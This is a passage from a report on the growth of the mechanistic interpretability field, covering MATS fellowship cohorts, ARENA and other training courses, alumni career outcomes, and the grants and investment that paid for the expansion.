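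The cut was slow at first. For summer 2024, Kidd expected 35 per cent of fellows to work on interpretability, which would still have made it the largest subject. Because the cohort had grown to about 90, that would have been about 31 people, slightly more than in the winter. By one mentor's rough count, the number of mentors doing mechanistic interpretability had risen from about 8 to 11, but their share had fallen because the list of mentors had grown from 23 to 39.

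The real reduction came in winter 2024–25. MATS reports that 24 of its prospective mentors were in interpretability, more than in any other subject, and that it accepted seven. That is an acceptance rate of 29 per cent, against about 50 per cent for everybody else. The interpretability mentors took more fellows each than the others did on average, so the subject ended up with 18 per cent of mentors but 23 per cent of fellows, or 18 people out of 77. Oversight and control overtook it with 24. (MATS sorted these fellows by their mentor's subject, so the comparison with the earlier 44 per cent is approximate.)

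MATS confirms in its summary of the cohort that it deliberately reduced the share of interpretability. Hostility to the subject can't explain the low acceptance rate, because half of the 12 outside advisers who rated applicants worked on interpretability, including Lee Sharkey, who also supervised an interpretability stream, and Nanda. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least seven out of ten, and chose selectively among those who scored between five and seven to make the program more varied. It hasn't published ratings by subject, but interpretability applicants most likely lost places in this middle group because there were so many of them.

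In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. The share appears to have peaked the following winter and returned to roughly its summer 2023 level by early 2025, though the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. The share for summer 2025 is unknown. If it had stayed at 23 per cent, the cohort of 98 would have included about 23 interpretability fellows, still fewer than in early 2024.

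### The other mentors, and what fellows built

Nanda, Sharkey and Alex Turner had been mentors since at least winter 2022–23. Sixteen new mentors joined for winter 2023–24, including Rumbelow, Stephen Casper, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who runs the interpretability organisation Timaeus.

One of the more influential early results was the work on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour without retraining it. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest thing that had happened because they took part, one credited the third program with this entire line of work, along with research on a network that solves mazes. The answers were anonymous, but this one fits Turner's stream.

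The summer 2024 papers that MATS lists give an idea of how different the streams could be:

- With Sharkey, Kola Ayonrinde and Michael Pearce proposed a new way to judge sparse autoencoders. Instead of preferring the one with the fewest active features, they preferred the one that gives the shortest overall description of the network's activity. On images of handwritten digits, this favoured features for significant line segments over features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.
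- Maximilian Li worked with Garriga-Alonso and others on a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They found an internal plan that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level the network often moved in circles, which gave it extra steps of computation before it had to commit itself.
- Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori, with Jason Gross, studied very small networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra. They turned their explanation of the networks into a mathematical proof about performance, which guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained.
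- In Nanda's stream, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask changed how sparse autoencoders ration their features. An existing method allowed the same number of active features on every input. Theirs fixed only the average, so complicated inputs could use more, and the rewritten activity came out closer to the original.

All four used small networks or small language models, so ten weeks and modest computing were enough to produce a result. Some later streams were different. MATS's *Transluce* describes one under Jacob Steinhardt, the company's chief executive, that builds tools for examining AI agents and offers more than two hours of individual meetings a week.

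MATS says that about 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 people if it means 10 per cent of the 446. Its examples include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs. Another fellow co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, during or soon after the summer 2024 program. Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research are small and together have 12 of the 122 full-time equivalents at the ten interpretability organisations McAleese lists. Apollo Research is bigger, but interpretability is only part of its work.

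Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a former MATS fellow, says the company almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. He is better placed to know than anyone else, although MATS chose the quotation for a recruitment post. Hobbhahn later mentored fellows himself and advised MATS on which mentors to accept. A program whose graduates return as mentors can grow without constantly finding new senior people, but it may also become more insular.

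### Where the alumni went

MATS has published three similar figures for the share of its alumni who stayed in AI safety, but only one comes with an explanation of who was counted.

| When | Claim | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024 | 78% work on AI alignment or control | 72 survey respondents from the first four programs |
| Around the start of 2026 | "About 80%" work directly in AI safety or security | "Alumni", method not stated |
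| Autumn 2026 | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Alumni from before 2026, method not stated |

The 2024 figure of 78 per cent combines the 49 per cent of respondents who were working or interning on alignment or control with the 29 per cent who were doing alignment research independently. It is not an employment rate, because independent research can be a stable career but can also mean a few months on a grant while looking for a job.

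More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey. The true share working in AI safety could therefore have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if no non-respondents worked in the field, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did. It was probably below the 78 per cent found among respondents, because people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

The change from 80 to 75 per cent may reflect a decline, but the later figure, from MATS's applications page for winter 2027, is based on a different description of the work and a different group of alumni. MATS explains neither number. Some alumni may have left this work, the definition may have become stricter, or the count may have been more careful, and a five-point change is too small to show which.

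MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, which drew 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another unsigned analysis of the program's data, warns that the people who chose to answer were disproportionately engaged and successful. MATS hasn't said whether the 80 per cent came from that survey. If it did, it has the same weakness as the 2024 figure, in a worse form, because 123 is little more than a quarter of 446.

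Nanda makes narrower claims that are easier to check. In August 2025 he said that seven of his past fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and that two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He also said he had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years. If the seven are all among those 50, they make up 14 per cent, but he doesn't say whether they are, and some of the 50 were still in the program or had only just left. He names one of the seven, Arthur Conmy, who leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Conmy already had several interpretability papers when he joined the stream, so Nanda can take only part of the credit.

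Mentors had expected more fellows to be capable of getting such jobs. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, they thought 23 of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. They were predicting ability across all subjects, and the labs had limited openings.

MATS does not break down any of its three percentages by subject, which makes it hard to explain the growth of interpretability in particular. If summer 2024 went to plan, the three programs from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25 had roughly 75 interpretability fellows in total, a large number for a field with perhaps 100 to 170 full-time jobs in 2025. Some of the fellows must hold those jobs, but others will have moved to evaluations or control, returned to a doctorate or left AI safety. MATS has not published how many took each path.

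## What did ARENA and other short courses add?

To get a place at MATS, a newcomer usually had to be able to run experiments already. Short courses taught the programming this required and introduced people to interpretability. The best documented is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a course of about five weeks in London. At least 115 people attended between May 2023 and October 2025, and many others used its free online exercises. ARENA made the methods of mechanistic interpretability much easier to learn, but its reports don't show how many of those who learned them went on to work in the field.

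### Five weeks of programming in pairs

In 2025, the ARENA course began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks covered, in order, transformers and mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and evaluations of language models, with one week for each. Participants spent the last week on a capstone project, a small piece of research they chose themselves.

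After a morning lecture, ARENA participants spend most of the day in pairs, working through written exercises in which they write code to build or examine a model. Teaching assistants help any pair that gets stuck. In the evening, participants rate how the pairing went, and ARENA feeds the ratings into an algorithm to find better matches. On one day, they build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

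The interpretability week covers TransformerLens, induction heads, superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders, and participants reproduce results from well-known papers. One of these results concerns indirect object identification. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary", and the task is to find the attention heads responsible. The model assigns a score to every possible next word, so a simple measure of its preference is

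*d* = score("Mary") − score("John")

The next step is to alter the sentence so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. Participants run the model on the altered sentence, but replace the output of one attention head with the output that the same head produced on the original. They can then calculate how much of the original preference comes back:

recovery = (*dₚ* − *dₐ*) / (*dₒ* − *dₐ*)

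where *dₒ* is the preference on the original sentence, *dₐ* on the altered one and *dₚ* on the altered one with the replacement. A value near 1 means that this head almost restores the original answer by itself, and a value near 0 means that it makes no difference. Repeating the test for every head shows that only a few matter much. They include "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

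Two competent programmers can reproduce this analysis in about a day, but it is harder to tell whether the explanation is complete. In the discussion of *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, one of the researchers who had described the circuit reported a stricter test that preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. Under this test, the average preference for the right name fell to 22 per cent of its original size, with a very large spread. Participants who do the exercise learn a standard method and see it work on a case where other people already knew roughly what to look for.

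ARENA isn't meant for complete beginners. It selects participants through a coding test and interviews, and chose 33 people from about 350 applicants for each of ARENA 4.0 and 5.0. That is about 9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for MATS in winter 2023–24. Ten participants in ARENA 4.0 had more than four years' experience as software engineers. In ARENA 5.0, eleven of the 28 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight were already alignment researchers. The next cohort was more mixed, with four undergraduates and only one alignment researcher.

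### The cohorts from 2023 to 2025

ARENA's first cohort had five full-time participants. *ARENA 2.0* (O'Rourke and McDougall, 2023) describes the second cohort, and ARENA has published a report on each cohort since the fourth.

| Cohort | Dates | Participants | Interpretability rating | Careers at the end of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | At least 16 | Material: 9/10 for both challenge and structure (medians) | One hired by OpenAI soon afterwards |
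| 3.0 | Early 2024 | 11 | No figure | No figure |
| 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | 33 | Confidence in three tasks: 5.64/7 at the end | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs; 24 applying or planning to |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 | Own skill: 3.4/10 before, 6.1/10 after | 8 had confirmed positions, mostly from before the course; 19 applying or planning to |
| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 27 | Own skill: 3.7/10 before, 6.1/10 after | 4 had confirmed positions; 23 applying or planning to |

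The figure of 16 for ARENA 2.0 counts only people who answered the final survey, so the cohort may have been larger. The ratings in the first three rows can't be compared with the later ones because participants in 2023 rated the teaching material, while those in 2024 rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, with no score from before the course.

### How much of the course was interpretability?

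In 2023, transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 24 taught days, more than any other subject. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that the course should have been more balanced. Their reasons for the emphasis included quick feedback from experiments and how easy it was to start. But they also thought mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material for it.

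If they were right, ARENA helped create some of the demand it met. That year's capstone projects fit this explanation. Of the four that O'Rourke and McDougall highlighted, three examined a model's internals: one looked for the source of a maze-solving network's mistaken goals, another traced how information moves through a language model, and a third searched for a "truth direction" in a model's activity. This is weak evidence, because the teachers picked the examples and the participants may have already been interested in the subject.

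By autumn 2024, interpretability took up one of ARENA's four taught weeks. ARENA had added a week on evaluations, which it considered a crucial part of AI safety that lacked good teaching material. Eight of the 27 participants in ARENA 6.0 said the course was too short, and one of the main reasons they gave was that interpretability could have filled two weeks, but ARENA kept the existing timetable.

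Interpretability was the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0, held in 2026, up from eight of 27 in the previous cohort. ARENA then made its largest expansion of the course material. The interpretability additions include attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another to produce a particular output, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A new chapter covers, among other subjects, interpreting models that reason step by step.

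Interpretability was again the favourite in ARENA 8.0, though with only nine votes out of 26. Only one participant asked whether the course should give it less emphasis because the industry's priorities were changing, and ARENA had just added material on the subject. Interpretability still had its own week, but the methods taught in it were changing, and the course covered more alternatives than in 2023.

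### What confidence at the end of a course can show

Participants in ARENA 5.0 rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at an average of 3.4 out of 10 before the course and 6.1 after it. Their average rating for a specific task, identifying a circuit, rose from 4.0 to 8.0. The results for ARENA 6.0 were almost the same. Some improvement is unsurprising after a week of full-time practice, and the rise in the task rating suggests that participants felt able to repeat what they had practised.

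But ARENA goes further and says its participants became competent practitioners who can contribute to interpretability research. The surveys can't establish this because they don't measure research taste and, like the MATS self-ratings, lack a comparison group.

The starting scores are also a problem because beginners may not know how much there is to learn. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 said this had made their first ratings too high, in which case the change in score would understate their progress. When ARENA 7.0 participants were asked to look back at their first ratings, roughly equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low or about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been broadly accurate, and more thought they had underestimated themselves than overestimated. These errors probably don't all push the average in one direction, but these later assessments are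 also self-reported.

ARENA 8.0 also shows that participants' confidence can be only loosely related to how much material they cover. Several said the interpretability week was too intense, and some reported that they and others had got only about halfway through it, yet average confidence in identifying a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall saw the need for better measures and wanted to assess each capstone project on originality, depth of understanding and whether other people could replicate the result. Consistent assessments of this kind would measure research ability much better than the surveys, which remain the main evidence in ARENA's later reports.

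Participants were also surveyed on how long they would have needed to learn the interpretability week's material alone. They estimated 3.7 weeks in 2024, and 3.1 and 3.5 weeks in the two 2025 cohorts. If these rough estimates are right, the course saved each person two to three weeks on interpretability. That is useful, but it is a small part of the time it takes to become a researcher.

The larger benefit may be that people finish the material. One ARENA 8.0 participant said the course had provided the structure and motivation to learn it at all, though not much faster than self-study would have been. The strongest figures come from TARA, a part-time Australian course that used ARENA's material. Its 19 graduates estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent on average, and nine of them put it at 30 per cent or less.

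### Did participants get jobs?

In the last three cohorts in the table, 16 of the 88 participants (18 per cent) finished with a confirmed full-time position in AI safety. This share doesn't measure what the course achieved, because some participants already had their positions when they arrived. ARENA says this was true of most of the eight people with positions in the spring 2025 cohort, and that they wanted to learn skills for the job. In ARENA 8.0, all six confirmed positions predated the course.

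ARENA attributes one part-time role and at least five unfinished hiring processes directly to attendance at its three cohorts from September 2025 to June 2026, which had 82 participants in total. These numbers understate the full effect, because ARENA collected them on the last day of each course, before most people had had time to find work. They also cover AI safety as a whole, with no separate figure for interpretability.

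Later outcomes are known only for some individuals. In the comments below the 2023 report, a member of the team said that all five participants from the first cohort had gone on to relevant work, including an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and places at MATS. Some had done more than one of these things. Liza Tennant, who took part in ARENA 5.0 as a doctoral student in reinforcement learning, was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she spoke to the next cohort. Her case shows that a participant can get a lab job after the course without the course having led to it, and that the job may not be in interpretability.

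Some people were at risk of leaving safety research altogether. One ARENA 2.0 participant wrote in the same discussion that there was a good chance they would work on improving AI capabilities the following year, because they had gone months with little or no funding. The machine learning skills that ARENA teaches are useful in both safety and capabilities jobs. ARENA selects people who already care about safety, which reduces the risk of their leaving but can't remove it.

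### The free exercises and the courses that copied them

ARENA's teaching reached well beyond the London office. When O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023, the exercise website had received more than 2,800 unique visitors, and a Slack group for people studying the material had over 300 members. A visitor may have looked at one page and left, so neither number is a count of people trained.

Neel Nanda's MATS stream relied heavily on ARENA's exercises during one training phase, and six of the 15 participants rated them among their three most helpful resources. ML4Good, another short course in AI safety, asked to use parts of the material, and people planning a mechanistic interpretability program in Southeast Asia contacted the ARENA team.

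The clearest example of a full local copy is TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It served people who couldn't leave a job, a degree or a family for five weeks. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks and averaged almost three and a half hours of study between sessions. Of 46 applicants, 21 started and 19 finished. A refundable deposit of 150 Australian dollars helped discourage people from dropping out.

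TARA spent five of its 11 taught weeks on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, a larger share than ARENA gave the subject. The organisers left out reinforcement learning because they had too little time for the whole curriculum. Participants were least confident about the material from the last of the five weeks, which covered a network trained to play the board game Othello.

The outcomes were modest but encouraging for a part-time course. One graduate accepted a place on a research program, and three found part-time AI safety roles because of their projects. Another was turning a project into a paper on using probes to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a language model. The course cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, although volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free.

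A reasonable guess is that between 50 and 300 people had learned interpretability from ARENA's materials without attending in person by the end of 2025 (own estimate). The 15 people in Nanda's stream and TARA's 19 graduates make 34. If all 300 members of the Slack group had tried to finish the materials and succeeded at the rate TARA's graduates estimated for themselves, about 125 would have finished. That figure is probably too high for the group as it was in 2023, since joining required no commitment and some members had attended in person, but it leaves out two further years of use and everyone who never joined. Even 50 people would be a substantial addition to the 115 or so who attended ARENA.

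### Other ways in

Redwood Research tried a different approach in the winter of 2022–23 with REMIX, a month-long program in which participants worked in parallel on real interpretability problems. It asked them to explain particular behaviours of a language model and to test each explanation with causal scrubbing. This method takes the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant, replaces it with activity from other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

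Redwood planned to accept 30 to 50 people into REMIX for a month, at a time when perhaps 15 to 30 people had full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability. REMIX was as much an experiment in whether research could be done this way as it was a training course.

EleutherAI's summer program in August 2025 was larger and less focused, with interpretability as one of several subjects. It had no budget. The organisers expected about 100 applications but received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and 99 were still active at the end. At least four workshop papers followed, and most of the people involved had not published before. Only one of the four, on using directions in a model's activations to reduce false statements, is clearly close to interpretability. The others are about piano music, audio compression and the spatial reasoning of models that process images.

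SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs newcomers with research mentors, is even larger. A forum comment, *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, says that SPAR accepted about 300 people in its latest batch, roughly three times as many as MATS. The writer, who appears to work for MATS, would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS participant, but acknowledges possible confounders and suggests tracking graduates of several programs over time. Tracking graduates would be a better basis for comparison than the opinion of a rival program's staff. Because participants work part-time, SPAR's headcount also overstates how much research they do.

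For people at an early stage, Apart Research runs monthly online hackathons, where they can try a research problem without giving up a job. LASR Labs offers people further along a mentored research project, and TARA's organisers list it beside MATS as a destination for their graduates. Attending a hackathon shows interest but is much further from research training than a place at LASR, so it would make little sense to add the two programs' participant counts together.

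### Why the programs cannot be added up

Adding up everyone who took part in these programs would overstate the number of new interpretability researchers, because most participants weren't studying interpretability and some took part in more than one program. One round each of ARENA (27), TARA (19), EleutherAI's summer program (99), SPAR (about 300) and MATS (98) adds up to about 543 participants, which is more than even the broad estimate of 200 to 500 people for the entire interpretability workforce in 2025.

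The overlap is partly deliberate. MATS advises applicants to gain research experience at programs like SPAR and to improve their engineering at ARENA or ML4Good. Can Rager, for example, did ARENA before MATS. One participant in EleutherAI's program became a MATS fellow straight afterwards and said the program had made the difference to their application. People also move in the other direction. Eight of the 26 people who completed ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some of them had just finished another program.

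Nobody has published a count of how many people moved from ARENA to MATS, so the overlap could be small or include a large share of ARENA's graduates. O'Rourke and McDougall mention that several participants in the 2023 cohort went on to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, but give no number.

Adding up applications from successive rounds also overstates the number of people who wanted to enter the field, because it counts some people more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for its tenth program, or 26 per cent, had applied before. ARENA lets people defer, and three of those it selected for its sixth cohort moved to the seventh.

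One person might attend TARA, go to ARENA the following year, enter Nanda's online training phase, complete the MATS research phase and then join a lab. Five organisations or program stages could each report a success, although the workforce grew by only one person. A reliable count would require tracking named individuals from one program to the next and recording what they were working on a year or two later.

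## Who paid for the growth outside the large labs?

Much of the money came from one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported many individual researchers, and from 2024 the US government and venture capitalists also paid for some of the growth. Open Philanthropy's grants for interpretability, plus a proportionate share of its grants to MATS, total a little over $10 million. That was a lot for the perhaps 15 to 30 full-time jobs in the field at the end of 2022, but modest by 2025, when there were 100 to 170.

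### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy often funded people who already led research so that they could hire others. It began supporting David Bau's group at Northeastern University in April 2022 and later raised the group's two-year funding from $562,128 to $1,095,017 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). A separate award paid for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in Bau's lab (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023).

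Some grants also paid for teaching. According to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024), Atticus Geiger's group received money to do research, write free course materials and run a mentorship program. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, an entry in an online database, lists a $230,000 grant to Leap Labs, a start-up, and notes that Open Philanthropy relied mainly on an outside technical adviser's recommendation.

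| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Nora Belrose's research and the hiring of assistants, over four years | Open Philanthropy |
| Bau's group | $1,095,017 | Research on large language models, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | Whether language models represent their users and themselves, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
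| Geiger's group | $737,000 | Research, teaching materials and mentoring, over two years | Good Ventures |
| Bau's group | $562,128 | Research on large language models, over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 | Methods that work on any type of model | Longterm Wiki |
| Bau's group | $116,072 | Marks's position | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | $100,000 | A more interpretable alternative to the transformer | Open Philanthropy |
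| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent research | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | $50,000 | Interpretability research | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total (own arithmetic)** | **$6,602,490** | | |

The total is a minimum. It leaves out Bau's first grant and any general support for safety organisations that employed interpretability researchers. It also leaves out other funders, such as the Longtermism Fund, which gave the Harvard group another $110,000, according to Giving What We Can.

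MATS received about twice as much as all these recipients together, though most of its fellows worked on other subjects. By our arithmetic, Open Philanthropy awarded at least $13.5 million for the program between November 2022 and December 2024. This total includes $1,538,000 for the third cohort and $245,000 that went to Conjecture, as Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records. Those two awards can't go into an interpretability total because interpretability's share of the early cohorts is unknown.

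The later awards can. Open Philanthropy gave $1,240,840 for the summer 2023 cohort. In November 2023 it supported the two charities that ran the program together, with $2,641,368 from Open Philanthropy for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $732,631 from Open Philanthropy for AI Safety Support. Four awards followed in 2024:

- $2,381,609 in May, from Open Philanthropy (2024) to AI Safety Support
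- $3,382,029 in June, listed in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024)
- $709,567 in October for the extension phase, listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026)
- $660,000 in December for research costs, listed in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024)

The table below multiplies these awards by the share of interpretability in each cohort.

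| MATS programs | Awards | Interpretability share | Implied amount (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | $1.24 million | About 20% | $0.25 million |
| Winter 2023–24 | $3.37 million | 44% | $1.48 million |
| Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | $7.13 million | About 29% | $2.09 million |
| **Total** | **$11.75 million** | | **$3.82 million** |

This estimate assumes that an interpretability fellow cost as much as any other fellow and that each award went to the program closest in date. Adding the grants in the first table brings the total to about $10.4 million. Open Philanthropy also issued a call for technical safety proposals in 2025, but that was too late to explain much of the growth up to that year.

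### Small grants after the collapse of FTX

The LTFF makes much smaller grants, often to one person for six months or a year. It gave Logan Smith, an independent researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that Smith and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in language models. The fund had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper.

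Zhang, who wrote the account, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had funded to work on sparse autoencoders. He ranked their work and Anthropic's among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method. Zhang found the objection plausible but said he lacked the expertise to settle it. The grants may have helped Anthropic find staff even if the independent researchers' paper contributed less to the science than Anthropic's.

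Money for this kind of work became scarcer at the end of 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to such projects, collapsed that November. Zhang and colleagues don't name FTX, but they say the LTFF first raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available overall. The fund raised the standard several more times when its own money ran short, and the shortage was worst around September 2023.

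The LTFF paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months from January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). In the next 11 months it paid out $5.36 million, 36 per cent less per month. Excluding applications it rejected without a full evaluation, its acceptance rate fell from 50 to 23.7 per cent.

The fall in funding was only part of the reason, because demand for grants also rose by about half. The fund evaluated roughly 41 applications a month in the earlier period and 61 in the later one (own arithmetic). These figures cover all the LTFF's subjects, including biosecurity, so they can't show how much of the extra demand came from interpretability researchers.

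Open Philanthropy helped end the worst of the shortage by giving two dollars for every dollar others donated. Zhang, who posts as Linch, estimated in September 2023 that the LTFF had about $3.3 million more after matching and was no longer very short of money for the next six months. By spring 2024, the fund's standard for grants had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level, which was still higher than before FTX collapsed.

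The LTFF then became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability in particular. Its managers thought that other funders and employers were now giving the subject more attention, and they wanted to encourage work on other safety problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the tightening as mild to moderate.

### What a lower stipend bought

MATS also had to economise in winter 2023–24. It cut fellows' stipends from $40 to $30 an hour, which Rocket and colleagues say made room for about 18 more people. The decision followed a survey of former fellows, who on average would have accepted $13.50 an hour. Of those surveyed, 85 per cent would have been satisfied with $30, and 35 per cent would have come for nothing. However, the survey could reach only people who had accepted the old stipend, and MATS heard of one person who didn't apply because the new one was too low.

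The figure of 18 makes sense if stipends were the only cost. At 40 hours a week for ten weeks, a fellow cost $12,000 at the new rate and $16,000 at the old one. Another 24 people in Nanda's online training phase got $4,800 each, which would have been $6,400 at the old rate. The stipends for 63 fellows and 24 trainees therefore came to $871,200. At the old rate, that sum would have paid for the same trainees and

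($871,200 − 24 × $6,400) / $16,000 ≈ 45 fellows,

which is 18 fewer than 63.

But fellows also need housing, desks and computing. Open Philanthropy's awards for that winter averaged about $54,000 per fellow. At that cost, the lower stipend would have paid for only about five more fellows. The true number is probably in between, since some costs, such as program managers' salaries, don't rise with each extra fellow. If 44 per cent of the additional fellows worked on interpretability, as in the whole cohort, the cut added between two and eight interpretability researchers.

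Fellows who wanted to continue after March usually needed another grant. Forty-two applied to the LTFF for extension funding, and it funded 30 of them. Five others already had grants they could use. In total, 35 people had outside funding, close to the 36 whom MATS had accepted for the extension. The numbers are close because MATS treated outside funding as independent evidence that a project was good. The LTFF therefore helped choose who stayed in the program as well as paying for them. If it funded every subject at the same rate, about 13 of the 30 were interpretability researchers.

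The fellows' success rate of 71 per cent was three times the LTFF's overall rate in the period to March 2024. They had already passed a difficult selection process, and MATS had prepared them well. The program modelled their research plans on the LTFF's application form, and Thomas Larsen, one of the LTFF's grantmakers, gave a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the program, 69 per cent of fellows lacked confidence in submitting a grant proposal, but by the end 82 per cent felt confident.

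Even so, more fellows named funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the program than at the beginning. It was the second most common obstacle, after a lack of publications. Rocket and colleagues suggest that one reason is that fewer mentors were hiring their fellows straight after the program. They also point out that people who have just received a stipend are less likely to worry about money than people whose stipend is about to end.

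### Was the limit money or mentors?

Rocket and colleagues say that MATS was short of money in winter 2023–24, but they also call mentor time the limiting constraint. Both statements make sense if one thinks of the number of places as

places = min(*B* / *c*, *M*)

where *B* is the budget, *c* is the cost of each fellow and *M* is the number of fellows that the chosen mentors are willing to supervise. That winter, the budget was the smaller of the two. Most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for, and 15 people took part in Nanda's online phase without a stipend because there was no money for one. MATS could afford programming tests for only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants.

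When MATS asked mentors about taking one more fellow, 95 per cent said it would take time away from their own projects. More money would have filled the unused places, but it would also have slowed the research of some of the most experienced people in the field.

MATS says that the size of its budget depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors, so a strong list of mentors could increase *B* as well as *M*. MATS also relied on donors other than Open Philanthropy. Rocket and colleagues thank DALHAP Investments and many donors on Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly or give money to "regrantors" to distribute. They say the program could not have run without these donations.

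By spring 2024, the funding shortage had eased. Ryan Kidd wrote in the comments on the retrospective that money was not limiting MATS's summer plans. By the following winter, MATS was turning prospective mentors away, so the constraint was probably the number of mentors its advisers rated highly and the staff and space to support their fellows.

Founders had a harder time raising money than fellows. Kidd said in the same discussion that many former fellows were struggling to fund new organisations. Another participant guessed that $300,000 would pay for a team of three for about nine months and should be fairly easy to raise. Kidd thought the amount was somewhat low and asked why anyone would expect raising it to be easy.

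### Public money and investors

In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research platform on which academics can study the internal computations of large language models. The NSF said universities could not otherwise do this. Bau leads the project, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024).

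The NSF commits such a sum in stages. According to HigherGov, a database of US government awards, the agency had committed $6,191,643 by October 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. Even that partial amount is more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave Bau's group in the three grants above. But the money was for infrastructure, so it may have made many academics more productive without adding many people to the field.

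Investors, by contrast, paid for jobs. Goodfire opened in 2024 and, by McAleese's count, had about 29 full-time equivalents a year later. At $80,000 each, the annual amount Smith received from the LTFF, they would have cost $2.3 million a year, and start-ups usually pay experienced engineers considerably more. At the same rate, the whole $10.4 million from Open Philanthropy would have supported about 33 people for four years, with nothing left for offices or computing. Philanthropy on that scale could train newcomers and sustain academic groups, but it could not have paid for most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2025.

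By January 2026, the difficulty Kidd had described for founders had largely reversed, at least for companies. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with him, says money was plentiful for new organisations, especially for-profit ones working on interpretability and security, but founders, managers and executives were harder to find.

### Did grants create researchers?

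Grants probably did more to give interested people time for research than to make them interested. The best evidence is a survey in which MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have been doing if the program had not existed. Twenty-four per cent said they would have been doing alignment research alone, and 13 per cent said they would have been doing it with a mentor. Twenty-one per cent would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 per cent would have been taking classes.

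If interpretability fellows gave similar answers, about 10 of the 28 would have been doing safety research that winter anyway. Another 10 or so would have been at a company or in class, and the plans of the remaining eight are unclear. That suggests the program added between 10 and 18 people to the research workforce that winter, though some of them might have entered the field a year later without it.

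Several individual grants also seem to have made a difference. Jessica Rumbelow received seed funding to start an interpretability organisation, and ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* lists the launch of Leap Laboratories as the outcome. EleutherAI's grant was explicitly for hiring, and Marks's paid for a named position. A grant could also keep someone in the field when a project went badly. One independent researcher told Manifund that work on a small decision-making model had gone more slowly than planned and might be redundant. The researcher used the rest of the grant to move to sparse autoencoders.
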